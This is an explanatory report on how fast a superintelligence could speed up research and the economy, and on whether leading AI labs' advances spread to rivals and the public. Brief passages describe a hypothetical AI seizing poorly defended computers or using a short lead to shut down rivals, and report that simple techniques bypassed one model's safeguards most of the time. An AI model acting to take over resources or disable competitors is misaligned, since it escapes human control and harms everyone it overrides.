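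That adjustment may be too gentle, because in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. The best objection, which they credit to Phil Trammell in a footnote, is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so once researchers have done everything they can do side by side, more of them may add very little. At a given level of technology, each tenfold increase in effort makes progress 5.6 times as fast in the original equation, but in Trammell's version it adds only a fixed 2.6 percentage points or so to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort would then raise yearly productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%. That is still 13 times as fast, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case is no longer clear once this is included.

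They reply that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments, reanalyse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. They also argue that the average across all fields is what counts. Mathematics and computer science might advance so far that technology as a whole gained a century even if medicine gained nothing, which defends the calculation but wouldn't help someone waiting for a dementia drug.

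Factories might speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works nearly around the clock and does five times the work of a $50,000-a-year employee. It would earn back its price in under six months, and its owner could buy another. If robots could also build factories and more robots, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a slow start, since people would have to help build the first machines.

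This would be civilisation speeding up in most senses, but people would still think at their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to everyone in the last century having been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If that century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

### Offices and shops before laboratories

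Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect the economy to accelerate, but they expect this to come mainly from automating work across the economy rather than from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that formal research and development raised US productivity by about 0.4% a year between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, so research explains about a fifth of the growth. The rest came from sources such as more equipment per worker, better management and the spread of existing methods. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore add more value outside research than in it.

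Erdil and Barnett also think research will be hard to automate. A US government survey lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and they judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them. Only one of those six is among the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine, so most people would have lived through several waves of job losses before they saw explosive growth or great medical advances.

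On this view, the gains reach the wider economy early because ordinary businesses use the AI before it can replace scientists. Whether people who lose their jobs to it share in those gains depends largely on who owns the machines, as in Restrepo's model.

The estimate of a fifth covers a period when the number of researchers grew slowly. If AI multiplied research effort by millions, research could account for a far larger share of growth. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, so they disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly about what happens first and what matters most.

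AI research may be an exception to their order. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response to their article, points out that AI researchers earn very high salaries, work under little regulation and can tolerate many failed attempts if one succeeds. AI companies also know this job better than any other. Governments might also want research automated early, since faster progress in AI, chips and weapons would add more to national power than automated shops. If so, an AI company could automate its own research while hospitals and building firms still worked much as before.

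### Carrying the speed-up into people

Research or output can grow without improving human understanding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to avoid this by merging with their machines, so that faster machines would also make people faster. Vinge described a more modest version, intelligence amplification.

The original conference version of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that intelligence amplification is already under way, because every improvement in people's access to information adds something to their natural intelligence. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He thought this route was easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He proposed projects including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers,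 and advice systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

Vinge thought direct links to the brain would be much harder. He believed 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but researchers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system, and surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast channel while keeping the existing ones would be harder still. He suggested that the new channel might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

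Hanson expected the first human-level machines to copy the brain instead of extending it. They would be emulations, which are scans of particular people's brains running on computers, perhaps faster than the originals. In a reply on Econlib (2008), the economist Arnold Kling doubted that this could work, because a brain learns to catch a baseball by living in a body. A reader answered that an emulation able to learn the skill in a year or two would be impressive enough. Even if Hanson was right, few people would gain this way, because he expected firms to train a small number of emulations intensively and then copy the best of them many times.

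Timing is a bigger problem for all these routes. Developers can copy a better program to every computer they own, but a brain implant needs trials, surgery and a willing patient. Machines could be far ahead before many people had implants. A superintelligence might then design much better implants that let people catch up, if it or its owners wanted to help.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement would belong to the person. If someone asks their implant a question and it does all the reasoning, they have a convenient adviser but may understand no more than before. For human understanding to speed up, the person would have to be able to follow and question the reasoning. That might require changing the brain a great deal, and Vinge wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so far could have with the one it started as.

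## The case that the outside world limits the pace

Some writers think most of what a superintelligence could offer, not only brain implants, would have to wait for slow steps outside the machine. Even if its owners published everything it found and its only goal were to help, a gap would still open between its progress and humanity's, because experiments, construction and regulation take time and people change their habits slowly.

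### More's surge and Finney's shear

Max More made this case in the 1998 symposium. He doubted that human-level AI would turn into superintelligence quickly, and thought the improvement might take years, decades or even centuries. He also argued that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world only gradually, in "a Surge, not a Singularity". It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would speed up the rest of the economy a little, but would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

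His precedent was the business computer. Firms had used computers for decades, but productivity had only recently begun to improve visibly, as firms reorganised their work around them. His one exception, which later writers have emphasised, was that physical change might come quickly if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before the superintelligence did.

More also thought that the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were, and that one or a few would make little difference to the economy. This part of his argument looks weaker now, because developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow, so there would probably be many superintelligences from the start.

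On the email list that September, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could use them. He predicted a kind of "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Robin Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that growth had long been limited by how fast people could absorb change.

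Hanson and Finney could both be right. Suppose laboratories produce 100 useful ideas a year and society can absorb ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 10,000, society still absorbs ten, as Hanson's reply implies. But the pile of unused ideas grows about a hundred times as fast, which is Finney's shear. People would still gain something, because they could pick the best ten from a much larger pile. To gain much more, they would need AI that also helped society absorb ideas. Hanson's later forecast of a much faster economy assumes AI that can do this.

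### Why a few slow steps matter so much

A small amount of slow work can cancel most of the benefit of a very fast machine. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with eight spent on analysis, design and paperwork and two on watching how patients respond. If AI makes the first eight years of work instant but leaves the other two unchanged, development is five times as fast, and no improvement in the AI's thinking can raise that figure.

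Most of the gain also comes early. If AI did the eight years' work ten times as fast, the whole process would be about 3.6 times as fast. A hundred times as fast would raise this only to about 4.8. After that, shortening the trial would help much more than a cleverer machine. Cutting it from two years to one would nearly double the speed of the whole process.

This limit applies to each drug, not to medicine as a whole. If a thousand drugs went through two-year trials at the same time, patients would wait two years and then receive a thousand drugs. Slow steps delay progress most when experiments must be run one after another, as in Trammell's objection. They also matter more if the trials compete for the same doctors and volunteers.

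### The economists' version

Economists call steps like the two-year trial "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats an illustration from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The computer on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can do some parts of a job at almost no cost, but they don't speed up the other parts.

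Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. If σ is 1/2, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s), the same calculation as in the drug example, so output rises fivefold when s is 80%. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country only about 2% richer.

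Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid work infinitely well. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only from past technologies. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, although people displaced by AI could move into those tasks and raise that output.

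Forecasting the pace also requires an estimate of how fast weak links disappear. Researchers asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in several parts of the US economy and estimate when machines took over each one, which they call "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Income per person grew at about 2% a year throughout, so growth did not accelerate even as machines took over many more tasks.

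In the first of the two versions of the forecasts, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines of every kind improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Jones (2026) raised that growth figure from 10% to 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given five weeks later. In this faster version, incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

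These figures are less reliable than they look. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people do in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The faster forecast starts with growth above 4% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment. Neither forecast includes a superintelligence that could soon do every task.

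The model does show how much a few remaining human tasks could limit growth. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks and can never do the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Machines could sometimes remove much of the need for such a task without learning to do it, for example by inventing a pill that halts dementia.

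### AI as a normal technology

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hand a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. Real firms often take much longer. This delay is central to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

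*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the building of products, adoption, and the wider spread of use through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides of the same name give software as an example. The invention is the language model, and the product is an editor that uses it to write code. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In adaptation, people change what they expect of software, such as wanting it tailored to each user. A better language model directly speeds up only the first stage.

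Narayanan and Kapoor rejected fast takeoff in that essay and called superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Their forecast was therefore for a world without superintelligence, and doesn't directly apply to a world with one. Their more recent writing leaves more room for that possibility. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement intervenes, but also that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they take self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed.

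The history of electricity supports them up to a point. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers before electric motors did them much good. Electricity could not help them plan these changes, whereas an AI can redesign a hospital's schedule, write the training course and draft the application to the regulator. But it can't easily get everyone involved to agree. Kapoor and colleagues point to the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Jones uses the same technology to show that the technical work was also slow, as more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

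The limits that slow progress may not slow harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before doing harm with it. Jones's working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that a machine has to strengthen nearly all the weak links before growth accelerates, but someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one, perhaps by hacking the financial system.

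### Can a superintelligence remove the bottlenecks?

People who expect faster change mostly accept that bottlenecks exist. They doubt that the bottlenecks would last once a superintelligence was working on them.

Simulation could replace some experiments. Engineers already test many designs on a computer before building any of them, and a superintelligence might do the same with drugs. Kapoor and colleagues themselves complain that people often note that clinical trials are slow without asking the more useful question of whether computer testing or regulatory reform could speed them up. But a simulation can only work out the consequences of what its designers know. If nobody has measured how a certain protein behaves in old people's brains, somebody will have to do so before anyone can trust a simulated trial of the dementia pill. Researchers would also need to check the early simulations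 against real patients, so the first drugs might arrive hardly any sooner, though later ones might arrive much sooner.

AI could also direct human workers better, as it does in *AI 2027*. Someone who has never wired a building could do it correctly with an expert AI watching every move, and managers could waste less of everyone's time. A limited number of workers would get more done without waiting for new machines, but they would still tire, go home at night, and sometimes refuse to do what the AI asked.

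Robots could remove that limit. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, called this process an "industrial explosion" in 2025. They expect it to begin with AI directing human labour, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots that build more robots, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, would then take over the physical work, and the stock of machinery might double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as some living things do.

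Even if the number of robots doubled every year, which would be very fast by historical standards, growing from a million to a billion would take about ten years. A company's AI might go through many generations in that time. Reaching a billion would take less time if developers started with more robots, or if the doubling sped up as designs improved.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones and expects faster change. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that once machines can do the remaining human tasks, it won't matter much how severely those tasks had limited growth. Later weak links would be things like energy. Its evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on longer and longer computer tasks, which it expects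 to carry over to physical work. That is a large step, since a robot's hands can fail in ways that a program can't.

Still, the reply is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth also explodes once machines can do every task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and its critic therefore disagree mainly about when that will happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a newer model by Davidson and colleagues allows for an explosion even with bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

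Regulation is harder to put into such models, because a government can keep a bottleneck in place after the technical reason for it is gone. The 2023 review lists regulation among the things that could prevent growth from becoming ten times faster. Governments could also loosen rules, as with the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. A country that feared falling behind a rival might approve robot factories in months while still taking years to approve a medicine.

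### Which bottlenecks slow the machine too

Whether a gap opens between the machine's progress and everyone else's depends on which bottlenecks they share. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster models from their wider effects, much as Scott Alexander did. Many of the obstacles in this debate apply only to the wider effects.

| Bottleneck | Effect on the machine's own improvement | Effect on everyone else |
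|---|---|---|
| Trials on patients | Almost none | Delays new medicines |
| Rules for medicine, building and the professions | Little, except where developers need new data centres | Delays many products and services |
| Old habits and ways of working | Small, since an AI company can organise itself around AI | Large in most organisations |
| Human checking and approval | Lasts as long as developers insist on it | Often required by law |
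| Computing power for experiments and training | Direct | Felt when users compete for the same chips |
| Chip factories and power supply | Limits hardware, but not better software on existing chips | Limits how many people can use AI, and much else |

More's superintelligence works mostly at other organisations' pace because it is trying to change the world. One trying only to improve its own software would need far less from them. It would have no patients to recruit and few customers to persuade, and could run its experiments on computers its owner already had. A shortage of computing power might still slow it down, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. But if its own bottlenecks were mild, it could progress much faster than hospitals and building firms, even if they were free to use everything it discovered.

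Some bottlenecks could also start or stop affecting the machine. If governments required outside testing before a developer could train a stronger model, regulation would slow the machine as well as the hospitals. If the first robot factories made chips and power equipment, hardware might stop limiting the machine while patients were still waiting for clinical trials to finish.

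## Whether advances spread beyond the system that makes them

A superintelligence that could improve without patients or new factories could still lose its lead if others copied it. Rivals might learn its methods within weeks, and hospitals might rent its services. Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that machines might one day improve very fast, but they disagreed about locality, meaning whether the improvement would stay inside one project or happen across many at once. Much of that disagreement was about copying.

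### UberTool and the firms around it

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson pointed out that cycles of tools improving one another, like those of his imaginary company UberTool, are a normal part of economic growth and usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three such cycles in history have had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate. Anyone who expects UberTool to outpace everyone else therefore has to explain why its cycle would last and why other firms, which have their own cycles and can buy, copy and hire, would not keep up.

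Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. A lead tends to grow when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to shrink when firms need parts from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards make the leaks easier to use. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers. He thought the differences were smaller because information leaked far more by then.

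Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. Besides recursivity, he added that some advantages are exclusive. Any number of firms can use a good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could stop other AIs from using them.

### Countries and species

Yudkowsky later put Hanson's objection as a puzzle. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, why doesn't the country that knows most move further ahead every year? The reason is that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. He thought China was growing faster because it could easily import what others had already worked out.

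The genetic changes that improved the brains of human ancestors never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees kept widening. Yudkowsky thought an AI's redesign of itself might be more like those genetic changes than like knowledge passing between countries.

Knowledge spreads only where people can both reach it and use it, so having similar brains is not enough. People in the Americas before 1492 had the same kind of brain as Europeans but almost no contact with them, and they had not begun smelting iron, which Europeans had been doing for over two thousand years.

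Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could use each other's knowledge. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, in formats the other could not read. The second AI would find it easier to learn about apples from examples than to import what the first had learned.

He described two extreme outcomes. In the local one, a few projects keep their results secret, and one of them finds a basic improvement that the others lack. A rival only seven days behind might be too late if the leader used that week to gain the means to shut the rival down. In the global one, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, and nobody solves 90% of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88%. Inventors share because they earn more by selling an innovation to many AIs than by using it alone.

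Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome, mainly because he expected self-improvement to bring very large returns. For example, if a simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would have time to find it too. He admitted that even he didn't believe so extreme a case. He also partly conceded Hanson's point, because open-source chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared algorithms.

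Even the global outcome could leave people out, because human brains can't adopt a machine's improvements. Yudkowsky compared humans to North Koreans. An investor could sneak across the border and open a shop, but the money would earn more elsewhere, so only someone who cared about North Koreans would do it. In this report's terms, a method could diffuse among a thousand AIs with very little transfer to people.

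### What became of the argument

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was judging AI by visionaries' prototypes, which always take incompatible approaches. Most technologies begin in many styles and then converge on one, as cars did after early experiments with steam. He also thought an AI would need enormous amounts of content, so loners starting from scratch would lose to groups that shared. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

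Neither man predicted what happened next very well. The leading developers did converge on a similar design, the large language model. They built it by training a fairly simple mathematical structure on vast amounts of raw text. This is close to what Hanson had ruled out, although the text contained much of the human knowledge that he said an AI would have to inherit.

Yudkowsky was right that developers can't easily move concepts from one model into another. But they can get around this with distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training their own model on its answers. Yudkowsky saw the need to relearn from examples as a barrier to sharing, but relearning has turned out to be a practical way to share when another AI supplies the examples.

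Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, where he considered a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new design for an AI and keeps it secret. Within days to months, the team's AI is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together. Hanson thought this sounded like a comic-book villain's plot and gave fifteen reasons to doubt it. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

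One of Hanson's reasons was that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to how well it worked. Another was that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which needn't require a much better brain. If so, Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees partly supports Hanson, because the species that shared culture won. Muehlhauser considers Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local explosion, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than Hanson's wording suggests.

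Hanson's reasons for doubting a local explosion also apply mostly to one started by a small, obscure team. A local explosion now looks more likely to start in a large company, which could stay ahead by having more chips, even if its rivals knew all its ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese developer that learned an American company's best method might still lack the computing power to use it on the same scale.

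### How a short lag can hide a large lead

In the 1998 symposium, Anders Sandberg argued that if technological change builds on itself and moves faster than knowledge spreads, differences between groups will grow. People who get a useful technology early are more likely to get the next one early too. He did not think this always happens. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich had one, but by 1998 it was an ordinary possession. He added, however, that the outcome depends on how fast technologies spread compared with how fast new ones appear.

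Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because it wouldn't have enough specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. AI weakens this objection, since a company could copy an artificial specialist.

A simple model shows how the two speeds interact. It is this reference's own and not Sandberg's. The leader's level of technology, A, grows at a continuous rate g. The followers' level, F, has no growth of its own. Followers only copy, closing the gap at a rate of d per year:

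A′ = gA

F′ = d(A − F)

A′ and F′ are the yearly rates of change. If d is 1, followers would close about 63% of the gap in a year if the leader stood still. When the gap is small, there is little to copy and the leader pulls away. As the gap widens, followers gain more from copying, until both levels grow at the same percentage rate. The ratio of leader to follower then settles at

A/F = 1 + g/d

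The lag, ln(A/F)/g, is the time since the leader was at the followers' present level. The table keeps d at 1 and changes only g, the leader's growth rate.

| Leader's growth rate, g | Leader's level after a year | Ratio of leader to follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as high | 1.1 | about 11 months |
| 1 | 2.7 times as high | 2 | about 8 months |
| 10 | 22,000 times as high | 11 | about 3 months |

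Followers copy equally well in every row. But as the leader's growth rises, the lag falls from 11 months to 3 while the lead grows from 10% to a factor of eleven. A shorter lag therefore doesn't mean that the followers are catching up.

Followers may also make progress without copying. If they grow at a rate f on their own, the ratio falls to 1 + (g − f)/d. AI might also help them copy faster. If g and d are both 10 and f is 0, the ratio is again only 2, and the lag is about 25 days. In an intelligence explosion g keeps rising, so the leader's advantage keeps growing unless f or d rises too. Hanson in effect expected f and d to rise, because everyone would be buying and copying the same improvements. Yudkowsky expected them to fall behind g.

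### How far behind the followers are now

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Several earlier open-weight models were also roughly two to six months behind when they came out, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

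The size of the gap depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model did better on a different index, scoring 55 on its launch day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Open-weight models do worse on cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from China's Zhipu AI, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months, narrower than the six to ten months it found through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

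*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some developers may train their models to do well on the public tests, which could explain the difference. If so, a three-month lag on a general index may understate the real gap.

Even the longer estimates fit Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's, since several companies in two countries are within a year of the leader. But the same lag can mean a small or a large lead. In the model above, a lag of 93 days means the leader is about 1.3 times as far along if g is 1, and about 13 times if g is 10. Nobody knows which value of g is closer to the truth, because benchmark scores don't measure how much research a model can do. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first five months of 2026,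 and the difference in ability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures also leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi would be about six months behind instead of three. In *AI 2027*, where the public has Agent-1 while OpenBrain uses Agent-3, a comparison of public models would miss most of the company's lead.

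### Using an advance and being able to make the next one

People can benefit from a model without being able to build one. A subscriber gets only the model's answers, while someone who downloads the weights can also run and modify it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. But the weights don't include what went into making the model, such as the training data, the code, and what the developer learned from failed experiments.

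Many of a superintelligence's advances can spread through access to its answers alone. A university biology department could do ten years' work in one with only a subscription, though the speed-up would end if the company closed its account. A rival developer needs more than answers to keep up. Distillation, or training its own model on the leader's answers, can give it many of the abilities those answers show, but not the process that produced those abilities. The rival therefore needs new answers each time the leader improves, and it can't get them if the leader stops selling access.

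Some advantages are hard to copy even when a model's weights are published. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Downloading a model's weights doesn't give another developer access to those users.

The distinction between answers and methods might matter less with a superintelligence, because outsiders could ask it how to build an equally good system and might get a correct answer. To protect the method, its owner would then have to block such questions or keep the system private.

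For now, companies have commercial reasons to share. Leaders sell access partly to pay for chips, and followers may gain by giving their weights away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights could let other organisations run the model on their own computers. But a leader could lose its reason to sell access if its model became worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product. It might then keep the model to itself, as UberTool would.

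### When models are held back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company wanted to give a head start to defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

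The episode suggests that secrecy has limited power to keep an ability local. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so rivals probably had little chance to distil it, but Zhipu still produced a comparable model, perhaps by relying on its own research or on models that were easier to reach. Even so, five months was long enough for defenders to find thousands of weaknesses. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that there was little point in debating such restrictions when open-weight models were so close behind.

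Governments can also hold models back. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. The directive targeted foreign use of Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*), but *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) notes that the public also lost access to Fable.

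Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, while those models were still withdrawn, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that officials had vetted. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such releases but did not publish it. The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only".

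An order like the one in June can cut off a model's answers almost at once, but the developer keeps the weights and the method. If it can also keep using the model for its own research, the restriction may widen its lead over everyone else, by an amount that depends on how fast it is improving. Over the 19 days of the June withdrawal, a leader with g at 1 would improve by about 5%, and one with g at 10 by about 70%.

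## Whether AI research can accelerate without the rest of the economy

How much advantage a short lead gives depends on g, the leader's growth rate, and how high g can go depends on what the leader needs from everyone else. A company that can keep speeding up just by improving its software could pull far ahead on its own. But a company that needs more and more chips and electricity can't keep accelerating unless its suppliers do too, and they depend on mines, construction firms and power stations.

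A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. During 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to calculate whether one could happen. They mostly started from the same growth equations but made different assumptions about what stays fixed, so their answers differ.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, produces training data and gets more out of finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories turn out better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials.

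| Loop | Main delay | Rough odds that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new methods into factories and print enough chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

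AI will probably take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can easily collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and many of the experiments are physical. Chip production will probably come last because it needs advanced robots.

The later loops would add to the earlier ones, so an explosion driven by software alone, which needs the least from the outside world, is the least certain. If software can't sustain an explosion by itself, software and chip technology together might. Davidson and colleagues put the odds that this pair would accelerate at about 75%, and the odds for all three loops together at 90%.

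The evidence behind these odds is strongest for hardware. Each past doubling of research effort on chips produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The argument for factories is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots unless raw materials become much harder to extract. The odds come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call a rough research note. The odds also leave out regulation and conflict.

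A software explosion might also stop early. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for chips. They estimate that a thousandfold gain is about equal to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leading company would be well ahead, but would need the rest of industry to get any further. The wait could be long, since 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software.

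### When better software is enough

A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. For software, let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research gets done twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more research than the last one, because ideas get harder to find. One doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of efficiency, so a single doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The new research needed for each doubling grows by the same factor. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in speed gives the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before:

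2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. The next table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

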